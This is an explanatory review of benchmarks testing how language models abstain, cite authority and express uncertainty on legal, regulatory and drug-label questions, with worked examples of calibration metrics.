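Decision models are cheap to run. A thousand questions cost about 1.2 cents with pplx-decider and 66 cents with Gemini, so a firm could use pplx-decider to check every Gemini answer. Demir tested a simple rule that accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chooses the same option, and otherwise sends the question to a person.

To compare this with using Gemini alone, let k be the number of unnecessary reviews that do as much harm as one wrong citation. A review is unnecessary if the right holding was on the list. The figures come from 3,720 of the questions.

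| Per 100 questions | Gemini alone | Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 18.4 | 9.4 |
| Unnecessary reviews | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Total cost if k = 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
| Total cost if k = 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 |
| Total cost if k = 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 |

The check pays for itself when

18.4k + 3.0 > 9.4k + 12.7

which simplifies to 9.0k > 9.7, so k must exceed about 1.08. In other words, the check is worth having as soon as a wrong citation is slightly worse than a wasted lookup.

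This calculation leaves out the time people spend on questions that have no right holding. When the rule sends someone such a question, Demir counts it as a success and not as an extra review. The rule can add at most 9.0 of these questions per 100, because each was previously one of the wrong citations it removed. Counting them all would raise the extra reviews to at most 18.7 and the break-even point to about 2.1. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* paid a $5,000 fine, so most lawyers would presumably put k well above that point.

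The check still lets through about half of Gemini's wrong citations, because pplx-decider makes the same mistake. To reduce wrong citations further, a user can have a decision model veto any answer when the model's probability of "none" exceeds a threshold, and lower that threshold to veto more answers. If one wrong citation is as bad as ten reviews (k = 10), the best policy for most pairs of models brings wrong citations down to about 2% or less but sends more than half of the questions to a person. Demir knows of no measured value of k for legal research and offers 1, 5 and 10 only as illustrations.

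The reviews also require somebody to be available to do them. If the dry cleaner were preparing her own appeal, a flagged citation might just leave her with one fewer argument, so her k would be lower than a law firm's.

When pplx-decider checked GLM 5.3 Flash, an inexpensive generative model, 12.8% of the questions ended in a wrong citation. That is fewer than with Gemini alone, and the pair cost about a ninth as much.

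### Whether the models remember the cases

CaseHOLD uses public court opinions, which the models may have seen in training. A model might recall what *In re Bernal* held instead of working it out from the passage. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) tested for this by having a language model replace every case name and citation with a plausible invented one. GPT-4o kept the same answer on 88% of the questions, and its score, an average of F1 over the five answer positions, fell only from 0.744 to 0.728.

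Demir repeated the test on 500 questions and kept the 406 that passed automatic checks on the rewriting. Demir also made two further versions, one without the citation of the case in question and one with only that citation. Guessing would get 20% right.

| Accuracy on the 406 questions | Original | Invented names | Citation removed | Citation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 74.4% |
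| pplx-decider | 90.1% | 89.4% | 87.7% | 71.2% |
| Jev | 78.8% | 77.1% | 78.3% | 45.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.1% | 76.1% | 75.6% | 50.0% |

All ten models scored lower with invented names, by between 0.5 and 5.7 points. Demir concludes that the models know much of the case law but don't depend on it. The claim that they know much of it may be slightly too strong, because a citation can give the answer away. A model could guess from the name *CommScope v. CommScope* that the case concerns two companies with the same name, without remembering the case, and the right holding mentions the CommScope trademark.

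The second half is well supported for accuracy, but Demir ran these checks only on the original five-option questions, so they don't show whether recognising a case helps a model notice that its holding is missing. Results across models suggest that recognition isn't enough. Given only the citation, pplx-decider did nearly as well as Gemini and far better than Jev, yet it made more wrong picks than either when the right holding was missing. The checks also can't rule out that a model had seen the passages before, because the rewriting leaves most of the text intact. In Arvin's version, it changed roughly 10% of a typical passage.

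### How far the results carry

Demir used a single instruction, which ends with the question "Which holding statement is the one the citing court gave for that case?" The question implies that the right holding is on the list. Only the sixth option suggests that it might not be, and Demir didn't tell the model that a wrong citation is worse than an unnecessary "none". Changes in wording have shifted abstention by tens of points in other tests, for example those by Li and Gu, so the high rates of wrong picks may partly reflect the question. But a user who pastes in five search results and asks which one fits would probably use similar wording.

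Most of the generative models were small and inexpensive, and Demir ran those capable of reasoning at the lowest reasoning setting above none. A stronger model might decline more often, but a small medical test gives little reason to expect this. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested nine set-ups on 70 descriptions of patients, each with a list of possible diagnoses and the option "None of the above". In 18 cases, none of the listed diagnoses was right. GPT-6 Sol, a larger model than any OpenAI model in Demir's test, was the most accurate when the right diagnosis was listed, but it never chose "None of the above" in these 18 cases, even with more reasoning. GPT-6 Luna, used as a decision model, chose it in four of them, and Jev chose it in none.

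With 18 cases, a model that chose the option 15% of the time could score zero by chance. The models also had to pick "the most likely diagnosis", which pushes them towards naming a disease. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a larger model or more reasoning would solve the problem.

Jev's caution doesn't carry over to medicine in general either. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer with "none of the above" in 2,382 medical questions. Jev chose that option 66.3% of the time, and Qwen3.8-27B, a generative model that had to answer without reasoning first, chose it 68.4% of the time. When they instead kept the right answer and added an option to abstain, Jev abstained on only 4.4% of the questions, compared with 26.2% of the answerable legal ones. The comparison is loose because the medical and legal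 tests differ in the wording of their options as well as in subject, but a firm couldn't assume that Jev would be as cautious with statutes as it was with holdings.

Some of CaseHOLD's questions are also ambiguous. In one that Arvin reproduces, a candidate reads "holding that the doctrine does not apply in such circumstances", which would fit many passages. A model could understandably answer "none" when a holding that vague is the right one, or pick it when it has replaced the right one. The law student's 94% suggests that such questions are uncommon, although that is only one person's score on the original task.

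All the opinions are American, in English and from before 2021, so the test doesn't directly measure how models handle recent rulings or other legal systems. It also covers only one way for authority to be missing. Demir's replacements resemble the removed holding in wording, but the average similarity is low, at 0.28. A lawyer's search would often return several cases on the same point of law, and those would probably be harder to reject. A listed holding can also match the passage perfectly and still be a bad citation, because a higher court has since overruled the case or because the case comes from the wrong jurisdiction, yet CaseHOLD would still count it as the right answer.

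## When part of a statute or regulation is missing

In Demir's test, the models had to notice that the right holding wasn't on the list. With regulations, a model can have a provision that is relevant, current and correctly cited, and still not have the answer. Legislators usually put general duties in an act and leave the details to ministers and agencies, who set them out in decrees, rules and technical standards. A question about a duty tends to resemble the wording of the act, but the number or definition that answers it may be several documents below the act.

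South Korean fire-safety law has four levels: the act, an enforcement decree, an enforcement rule and technical standards. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used this body of law to build a benchmark, SearchFireSafety. They divided 131 statutes and regulations into 4,467 provisions and recorded which ones cite which others.

### "Floor area" in Korean fire-safety law

One question in the benchmark comes from a public petition website where officials of the National Fire Agency answer enquiries. It concerns the second floor of a building, which had a total floor area of 1,015 square metres and an open-air corridor along one side. The enquirer wanted to know whether the corridor counts towards the floor area when deciding if the floor is "windowless", a classification that requires extensive equipment such as sprinklers.

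Article 2 of the fire-fighting decree calls a floor windowless if its usable openings add up to no more than one thirtieth of the floor area. For a floor area of 1,015 square metres, the limit is just under 34 square metres of openings. If the corridor takes up 150 square metres and doesn't count, the limit falls to just under 29 square metres. A floor with 31 square metres of openings would therefore be windowless only if the corridor counts.

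Article 2 leaves the method of measuring floor area to Article 119 of a decree under a different statute, the Building Act. Article 119 counts the area enclosed by the centrelines of walls, columns or similar partitions. The agency relied on that definition in its reply and rejected the inner wall surface as the boundary.

A search for "windowless floor" finds Article 2 but may miss Article 119, which is about measuring buildings in general. Chae and colleagues tested several search methods on 876 real questions from the website. The better of two modern search models found 54% of the relevant provisions in its first ten results and 73% in its first fifty. Following the citations between provisions raised these figures only to 55% and 75%. A system that searches before answering will therefore often have Article 2 without Article 119, even if nobody has deliberately removed it.

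### Withholding the second provision

To test abstention, the team had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions about pairs of provisions in which one cites the other. Each question can be made answerable or unanswerable by changing which provisions the model receives. The floor-area question asks which definition to use for the one-thirtieth limit. The options are the building's outermost dimensions, the centreline definition, the usable interior, the sum of the rooms on the interior plan, and "Cannot be answered with the given information". A model with both articles should choose the centreline definition, and a model with only Article 2 should choose the last option.

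GPT-4o wrote 5,091 questions. The team discarded 1,076 that could be answered from the first provision alone, 58 that couldn't be answered even with both provisions, and 562 that were malformed or used phrases such as "according to the text provided". The team gave the remaining 3,395 to five models with no text, with both provisions, and with only the first. When the models had text, the team told them to answer only from it and to choose the "cannot be determined" option if the answer wasn't there. When they had no text, the team just asked for the most appropriate answer.

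| Model | No text: right | Both provisions: right | Both provisions: declined | One provision: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.60% | 85.24% | 13.43% | 72.10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.54% | 86.06% | 4.45% | 54.38% |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 58.38% | 81.72% | 8.13% | 52.31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.32% | 79.46% | 5.66% | 51.34% |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 65.13% | 84.47% | 5.33% | 42.97% |

Declining is the correct response in the last column. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B were less than a point apart in accuracy when given both provisions, but GPT-4o declined 18 points more often when one was missing. Part of that difference is general caution, since GPT-4o also declined three times as many questions as Qwen3-32B when both provisions were present. Withholding a provision raised GPT-4o's abstention rate by 59 points and Qwen3-32B's by 50, so GPT-4o still responded more to the missing provision. HyperClovaX-14B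 was nearly as accurate as the other two with both provisions, but it answered 57% of the questions when one was missing.

These are poor results for such an explicit instruction, especially as the gap in the floor-area example is easy to spot. Article 2 refers to the article that contains the missing definition, just as section 4 of the dry cleaner's regulations refers to section 9. The instruction probably helped, however, since GPT-4o declined only 14.90% of the questions when it had no text and no such instruction.

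GPT-4o also wrote the questions and the reference answers, which may help explain why it got only 1.33% wrong when it had both provisions. Of the five models, GPT-4o and Exaone 3.5 date from 2024, and the Qwen3 models and HyperClovaX from the first half of 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

### A test with somewhat newer models

A smaller Korean test includes GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. In *CALRK-Bench*, Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026) took 22 questions from legal aid consultations and gave models all, some or none of the provisions needed to answer them. Models given none of the needed provisions got related but unhelpful ones instead. The models then had to choose which further statute they needed from four options, one of which was that they needed nothing more. Identifying the missing statute comes closer to what the dry cleaner wants than answering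 only "cannot be determined", because a useful reply to her would name section 9.

| Model and reasoning setting | All provisions | Some | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 88.5% | 71.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5, low | 97.3% | 65.1% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 100.0% | 63.6% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 99.3% | 64.8% | 73.7% |

GPT-5 and Gemini both did worst when given only some of the provisions. More reasoning made GPT-5 better at recognising that it had everything but worse at identifying what was missing. It hardly changed Gemini's results. An ordinary Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had the highest score of any model when given only some of the provisions, at 75.7%. It scored only 32.7% when given all of them, because it usually asked for another statute it didn't need.

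Jung and colleagues suspect that a partial text leads a model to recall the rest of the law and so miss what is absent. They tried to interrupt this by putting unrelated Chinese legal text before the question. GPT-5's accuracy at the low reasoning setting rose by up to 4.4%, while random characters had almost no effect. This supports their explanation only weakly, because a gap is also harder to detect when part of the right material is there. The 279 questions come from only 22 consultations, so a few odd cases could shift the results considerably.

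### When the model knows the missing provision

Korean statutes are public, so a model may have learned Article 119 in training. If it chooses the centreline definition when given only Article 2, the test marks a true answer as wrong. Chae and colleagues call answers given without the second provision hallucinations, but some of them may be correct recollections.

The scores without any text suggest how common this could be. Qwen3-32B answered 60.5% of the questions correctly and 26.5% wrongly. If a model that doesn't know the rule picks at random from the four substantive options, three quarters of its guesses are wrong, so Qwen3-32B would have guessed on about 35% of the questions and been right by luck on about 9%. That leaves about 52% that it got right for some other reason. With one provision withheld, it answered 45.6% of the questions, so in principle all of those answers could have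 been true.

They probably weren't, because a model can also reject silly options without knowing the law. GPT-4o chose the right option in 66.6% of the multiple-choice questions without text, but a model judge accepted only 24.5% of its free-form answers to the real enquiries. The questions differed, and the judge was stricter than human readers, but the gap is too large to attribute entirely to remembered law. Chae and colleagues could have settled the matter by reporting how many of the answers given with one provision matched the right answer for both, but they reported only the total.

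Models make the same kind of error when they check citations. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) describes a court opinion that mentions a violation of section 600(2)(a) of a traffic statute. Models had to decide whether the opinion supported the claim that the appeal involved leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. That is an accurate description of the violation, but it appears nowhere in the opinion. Models frequently marked the claim as supported because they used information about the section from outside the opinion.

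An answer of this sort should count as a failure if the user asked what a particular text establishes. A lawyer checking whether an opinion supports a sentence in a brief needs to know what that opinion says, and a true statement from elsewhere doesn't tell them. Such an answer should also count as a failure in the fire-safety test, because the prompt restricted the models to the supplied text. In that case the model failed to follow an instruction, but it didn't necessarily invent anything.

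Answering from memory need not count as a failure if the user wants to know the law. If the dry cleaner's regulations were real and well known, a helpful model might reply that it remembers section 9 as covering only hospital laundries, that the section is missing from her extract, and that she should check the current text. She would learn more from this than from "cannot be determined". The same answer without the warning should fail, because she would assume that it came from the pages she supplied. The fire-safety test lets a model reply only with the number of an option, so it can't show whether the model would have disclosed that it was answering from memory.

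The warning is necessary because law recalled from memory may be out of date. Korea replaced its fire-safety code in 2022 with separate performance and technical codes, and Chae and colleagues report that models often reproduce the obsolete standards. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) examined 156,650 decisions by four Thai courts and found that half cite at least one provision that has since changed or been repealed. The share is 67% for the Supreme Court.

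In one of those cases, a woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused the claim in 2014 because the section then in force didn't list siblings among the heirs, but the 2015 version includes them. A model that uses the new text decides the old case wrongly, and one that relies on its memory of the old text would presumably reject a claim from a sister who is entitled to the money today.

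Akarajaradwong and colleagues also gave 13 open models the current text in place of the one the court had applied. Average scores fell by 0.45 points out of 10 on the 428 questions where the amendment had changed the rule, but didn't fall on the 331 where it had changed only the wording. A model's memory of an older version is therefore often harmless, but only the new text shows whether an amendment changed the rule.

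A tester can reduce the problem by inventing the law. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to encyclopaedia articles in *MemoReason*, replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with fictitious ones while keeping each question's structure. All nine models tested did worse on reasoning questions about the fictitious versions, although the models rarely gave the real-world answer by mistake. On questions the article didn't answer, the effect was inconsistent. With invented facts, one version of the small model OLMo 3 correctly declined less often and another more often. Removing familiar facts therefore makes a test easier to interpret but doesn't reliably make models more cautious.

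### Further training on legal text

The objection also affects the most worrying result in the fire-safety study. Chae and colleagues continued training both Qwen3 models on a collection of legal text, as a company might when building a legal assistant. Both models became more accurate when given no text and when given both provisions. But when one provision was withheld, they correctly declined to answer less often than before, which a developer who tested only with complete documents would not have noticed.

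Chae and colleagues conclude that legal training makes models more fluent and more committed to their answers, and worse at recognising uncertainty. The models may instead have learned some of the withheld provisions and answered from memory, which would fit their better scores without text. Comparing the extra answers with the withheld provisions would distinguish the two explanations. If the extra answers were mostly true, the training mainly made the models less likely to follow the instruction, but if they were mostly false, it made the models more likely to mislead people.

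A model that answers confidently from an incomplete file is dangerous when the law changes, even if its answer was correct when tested. Results from two models from one family, trained in one way, can't show how general the effect is, but a developer can easily check for it by removing a document and asking the question again.

### Right answers with the wrong authority

If a model answers from memory, the user can check it mainly by looking up the provision it names. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (Liao, 2026) tested whether that provision is the right one, using 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar examinations, each with a verified answer and a verified governing provision. Four models had to reason step by step before answering. The prompt didn't ask for citations, but the models usually gave them, as the exam's published solutions do.

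Liao then scored the answer and the authority separately. These are the results for the 118 civil-law questions, with five runs of each.

| Model | Both right | Only the answer right | Only the authority right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.2% | 63.1% | 2.7% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0% | 40.5% | 5.6% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.4% | 32.7% | 3.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 41.1% | 33.6% | 12.1% | 13.2% |

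Gemma answered 71% of the questions correctly but named the governing provision in only 11% of its replies. Qwen answered 75% correctly and named the right provision in 53%, so an ordinary accuracy benchmark would give the two models similar scores. In criminal law, between 15% and 22% of the models' replies named the right provision but reached the wrong answer, and a check of citations alone would have passed them.

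Some replies miss the governing provision because they cite nothing, which does less harm than citing the wrong one. But 41% of Gemma's civil-law replies gave the right answer and cited only provisions other than the governing one. In one case Gemma answered correctly in all five runs but never cited the governing Article 1146. It cited 15 other provisions across the runs, mostly different ones each time, which looks like guessing. Liao concedes that strict matching may count a legally relevant alternative as a miss. Multiple-choice questions also let a model reach the right answer by eliminating the others, so the mismatch between answers and citations may be smaller when models write freely.

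*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) found a related weakness in seven open models. When told to name the governing authority, they named the right one in at least two thirds of their replies. But when the experimenters replaced that authority with an unrelated one and kept the facts the same, their verdict often did not change. On questions from CaseHOLD, it changed at most 21.7% of the time. A correct citation is therefore poor evidence that the model used the authority to reach its answer.

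### Permission to leave out a citation

Liao also repeated the civil-law questions with an extra sentence telling the models that they could reason without naming an article if they were unsure of its number. This allows a narrower abstention than any described so far, because the model can still answer the question and decline only to name its source.

| Model | Replies citing an article, before | After | Change in accuracy |
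|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.7% | 5.3% | up 0.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.5% | 5.1% | none |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.7% | 4.9% | up 0.9 points |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 96.4% | 57.3% | down 2.3 points |

Three of the models almost stopped citing articles, but their accuracy barely changed. Most of the citations they dropped were presumably wrong. Before the change, about 85% of Gemma's replies with citations did not name the governing provision. But Gemma must also have dropped some correct citations, because it had named the governing provision in 10.9% of its replies and now cited any article in only 5.3%. Qwen, which was by far the best at recalling the provisions, kept the most citations.

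The sentence therefore seems to have prompted the models partly to be honest and partly to be brief, much like the added options in the logic and medical tests. It also didn't make them admit that they lacked an authority. Among the three models that nearly stopped citing articles, 86% of replies still appealed to the law in general terms such as "under the Civil Code". The dry cleaner can look up "section 4" and check whether it supports the answer, but she can do little with "under the relevant provisions". A better instruction would ask the model to name the article it thinks applies and mark it as unconfirmed.

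### Reciting a provision and marking the doubtful words

Liao tried something close to that in a separate test. It gave models the number of a statutory provision and asked them to recite the complete text, marking any wording they were unsure of. If they didn't remember the provision, they were to say so instead of guessing. A keyword program sorted the replies into those that admitted uncertainty and those that recited with confidence. Two human coders checked 50 of the labels, with a kappa of 0.94.

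GPT-4o-mini admitted uncertainty about every civil-law provision, while Llama did so for 92.4% of them, Qwen for 10.2% and Gemma for 9.3%. GPT-4o-mini's result is odd because in the exam it cited articles in nine out of ten replies without any sign of doubt. It could express doubt about a statute when asked directly, but it didn't do so in answers that relied on statutes.

Gemma's low figure may reflect overconfidence, since it found the governing provision for only 6.8% of the civil-law questions when asked to name up to three, but finding the right article for a set of facts is a different task from reciting an article whose number is given. The program also labelled recitations as confident regardless of their accuracy, so some of Gemma's confidence may have been justified. Nor did it check which part of a recitation was marked as doubtful, so a model that recited a provision correctly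 but marked one word as doubtful would get the same label as one that remembered nothing.

A fuller test would compare each recitation with the official text and count how many wrong words, and how many right ones, the model had marked as uncertain. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) did part of this. It had 32 models recite 200 German provisions from memory and scored the text, but did not ask them to mark uncertainty. The models that recited best also tended to write the best exam essays on public law, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Giving models the provisions cited in the reference solution raised their essay scores by only 2 to 6 points out of 100, so it seems worth measuring what a model remembers separately from how it uses text it is given.

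Marking doubtful words would still miss some serious errors. *CLaw* (2025), a test of Chinese statutes, found that the best model it tested, DeepSeek-R1, sometimes recited an outdated version, attached the right text to the wrong article number, or refused to recite a public law on policy grounds. A model that has memorized a repealed version perfectly has no doubtful words to mark, so it would need to express doubt about the version's date.

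### Drug labels and the regulator's definition of safe abstention

Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) face a similar problem with long documents when they assess a generic drug. They compare it with an approved drug, whose label sets out doses, risks and test results over many pages. Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026), a team that includes FDA staff, built *FDARxBench*, a benchmark of 17,223 questions from 700 labels. For 3,935 of the questions, the label is supposed to contain no answer.

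The team defines safe abstention as explicitly declining to answer when the label doesn't contain the requested information, instead of inventing an answer or drawing on outside knowledge. Using a true fact from elsewhere therefore counts as a failure, which is reasonable here because the officials need to trace every statement to a passage. The prompt told models to use only the label, list the passages they relied on, and reply "NOT_ANSWERABLE" if the label didn't settle the question. Declining a question that the label answers counts as a false refusal, which the team treats as a loss of usefulness rather than a danger.

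The ten models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The strongest declined about 99% of the unanswerable questions, far more than any model in the fire-safety test, but they also refused too many answerable ones. F1 for refusals ranged from 0.70 for GPT-5.2 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model. GPT-5.2's recall of 0.99 and F1 of 0.70 imply a precision of about 54%, so nearly half of its refusals were on questions the label answered. If the scores cover the full set of questions, GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of the answerable ones.

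In this test, inventing an answer to an unanswerable question lowers a model's recall, while refusing too much lowers its precision. Xiong and colleagues instead present precision as the measure of resistance to invented answers. On the first reading, the models differ mainly in how often they withhold information that is there, and hardly at all in how often they invent information that is missing.

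The refusals probably reflect trouble finding the right passage. GPT-5.2 answered 82% of the single-section questions correctly when it received only the passages it needed, compared with 54% when it received the whole label. If a model overlooks a passage in a long document and then declines to answer, the refusal accurately reflects what it found, but a reviewer would still have to search the label by hand.

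The near-perfect recall is partly due to how the team made the unanswerable questions. They inserted a medical term into a standard question and used a text search to confirm that the term appeared nowhere in the label. One example asks how to monitor BNP, a substance measured in blood, in patients taking a drug called New Day. A model can decline correctly just by detecting that BNP is absent from the label. In the fire-safety test, by contrast, the supplied provision covers the subject of the question and lacks only the detail asked for. A text search can also wrongly mark a question as unanswerable if the label uses another name for the same thing or states a general rule that covers the case. The team acknowledges that such questions don't represent the full range of unanswerable ones and proposes adding some that can be only partly answered from the label.

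At least one regulatory benchmark, *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026), already includes questions like that. They make up 13 of its 200 questions, and a correct reply must separate what the documents support from what they don't. For the building with the open corridor, a correct reply would give the one-thirtieth limit from Article 2, explain that Article 119 of the Building Act decree sets out how to measure floor area, and ask for that article before deciding whether the floor needs sprinklers.

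## Testing expressed uncertainty

An uncertainty flag should help readers judge how far to trust an answer. Testing one requires a measure of the model's confidence in each answer and a record of whether the answer was right. Testers measure confidence in four ways, which can give very different results for the same answer.

### Where the confidence comes from

The most direct way to test expressed uncertainty is to add a line such as "Give the probability, from 0 to 100, that your answer is correct" and record the reply. This works with any model, but the numbers tend to be high regardless of the quality of the answer. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Harsha and colleagues in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, whether their explanations were good or bad.

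In ordinary use, users are more likely to see words such as "probably", "I think" or "it appears" than a numerical confidence. Testers collect these hedges by reading ordinary replies, so they must decide whether a hedged reply counts as an answer or an abstention. Hedges are also harder to score than numbers, since one reader may take "probably" to mean 55% and another 90%. According to the research reviewed in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models' hedges don't reliably track their internal confidence and can differ from what people expect them to mean.

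A tester can also read a probability from the model's output. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. When the answer is a single letter or "yes", the tester can look up its probability if the developer makes these figures available. Decision models such as Jev return a probability for each option directly. A longer reply could word the same conclusion in many ways, so the probability of one wording is a poor guide to the probability of the conclusion. A high probability also shows only that the model gave this answer a higher probability than others, which can happen even when the question has no answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that the likelihood of a model's answer was only slightly better than chance at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

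The last method is to ask the same question several times and group the replies by meaning. If seven of ten replies tell the dry cleaner to register, the tester counts the model as 70% confident. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes ten times as much computation and misses any mistake the model makes every time. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), 36 of 1,855 answers were wrong although every other readable answer to the same question agreed with them. That is only 2%, but a model that overlooks the words "subject to section 9" could easily wrongly tell the dry cleaner "yes" in all ten replies.

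### The same question every day

Repeating the same questions over several weeks can show whether a chatbot's answers change over time, which ten replies collected in one minute can't. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a test in which staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They graded the replies by hand, using criteria that included consistency and the communication of uncertainty. Some questions were simple factual ones, and others concerned contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

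Many of the replies were accurate, and only a handful of cases were clearly inconsistent, including one in which a chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer. But someone who asks only once can't know that the next day's reply would differ. Consistent replies can also be wrong. If the rule changes in the fifth week, a chatbot that gives the same reply for all ten weeks is wrong for half of them, and Full Fact found chatbots presenting outdated information as current.

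Several chatbots also stated a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. A general warning that the answer might be wrong would have done little to fix this, because the reader needed to know which nation the rule came from.

### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Calibration is the match between confidence and results. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, 90 of them should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. The tester groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

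ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in the group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers ten questions about the solvent regulations, each with 90% confidence, and gets seven right. All ten answers fall into one confidence group, so the ECE is |0.7 − 0.9|, or 0.20.

The Brier score compares the confidence with the outcome for each answer separately, then averages the squared differences. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Each of the seven right answers adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each of the three wrong ones adds (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The score is therefore (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25. Lower is better for both measures.

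AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell them apart.

| Confidence in ten answers, seven of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
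|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% for all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90% for the seven right, 80% for the three wrong | 0.31 | 0.20 | 1 |

The model that gives 70% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The model in the last row has the worst ECE, but a user who learned to distrust any answer below 85% would catch every error. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so it is slightly better for the last model.

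The ECE in the last row also depends on how the answers are grouped. If the tester puts all answers with confidence from 80% to 100% in one group, the average confidence is 87% and the ECE drops from 0.31 to 0.17, although the model's replies are the same. ECE figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers group answers the same way.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than confidence that is unrelated to a model's errors. If labelled questions show that "90%" means 70% in practice, a tester can convert the numbers. But a conversion that keeps the answers in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged, so it can't make confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

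Measured calibration can depend heavily on which signal is used. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied models that had to pick the puzzle piece a person was describing. The probabilities read from the output averaged 97%, but only 53% of the choices were right, and the ECE was 0.44. When the researchers asked for a separate estimate of how likely each candidate piece was, the ECE fell to 0.15. The AUROC of these estimates was 0.65, meaning that a right answer would get a higher estimate than a wrong one about two times in three.

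The models' uncertainty estimates also tracked some causes of error better than others. As descriptions went from very detailed to vague, errors rose from 0% to 77% and reported uncertainty rose too. Adding similar-looking pieces raised errors from 19% to 50% but barely changed reported uncertainty. If the same holds for legal questions, a model may signal uncertainty when a question is vaguely worded but not when two provisions define nearly the same term.

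### Financial promotions under two British principles

*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tests whether language models can apply two standards from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to promotions for cryptoassets. One requires promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and the other, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Regulators often write standards like these instead of precise rules. The test, Principle-Bench, has 168 invented scenarios: 100 ordinary ones, 30 paraphrases, 28 meant to fool the model, and 10 borderline cases.

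The strongest method used a language model, gpt-oss with 120 billion parameters, to estimate how likely each promotion was to comply. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.22 and 0.27, too high to treat its estimates as probabilities. Sarkar then used 20 labelled scenarios to fit a curve that converts the raw estimates into probabilities (Platt scaling). On the remaining ordinary scenarios, the ECE fell to 0.04 for the "fair, clear and not misleading" standard and 0.10 for the Consumer Duty.

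In the Consumer Duty results after rescaling, some much weaker methods had almost the same calibration error. BGE-base and mxbai are embedding models, which compare a text with examples by similarity of meaning. AUROC here is the chance that the method ranks a random compliant promotion and a random non-compliant one in the correct order.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 74% | 0.98 | 0.096 |
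| mxbai | 50% | 0.17 | 0.106 |
| BGE-base | 50% | 0.54 | 0.109 |

BGE-base resembles the model in the earlier example that gives 70% every time. Its raw scores were all near 50% and its verdicts were right half of the time, so its calibration looks respectable although it can hardly tell a good promotion from a bad one. A regulator who compared only the last column would see little difference between the three models. Accuracy can also understate how well a model ranks. With an AUROC of 0.98, gpt-oss put nearly every pair in the right order, so its 74% accuracy probably reflects a badly placed cut-off between "complies" and "doesn't comply".

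The paraphrases shared at most five content words with any example the methods used for comparison. gpt-oss handled them well. Its agreement with a second language model, Kimi K2.6, was about the same on paraphrased promotions as on the originals under the first standard (a kappa of 0.86 against 0.85) and higher under the Consumer Duty (0.76 against 0.49). Agreement doesn't prove that either model is right, but rewording alone evidently didn't disrupt their judgments.

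The accuracy of gpt-oss under the Consumer Duty fell from 74% to 27% when non-compliant promotions included a few reassuring phrases, such as "Client can absorb a total loss". The published calibration figures cover only the ordinary scenarios. Unless the model's confidence fell along with its accuracy, probabilities fitted to ordinary promotions would be badly wrong for promotions with these phrases.

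The labels are a weak point because gpt-oss wrote each scenario itself to match a verdict chosen in advance, which then served as the reference answer. Its own scenarios may be easier for it to judge than real promotions, and nobody outside the project checked the labels. The test also assumes that every promotion either complies or doesn't. For a standard as open as "good outcomes", a probability of 60% might accurately describe unsettled law, but ECE and the Brier score would treat it as doubt about a fact.

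### "None of the above" and "I don't know"

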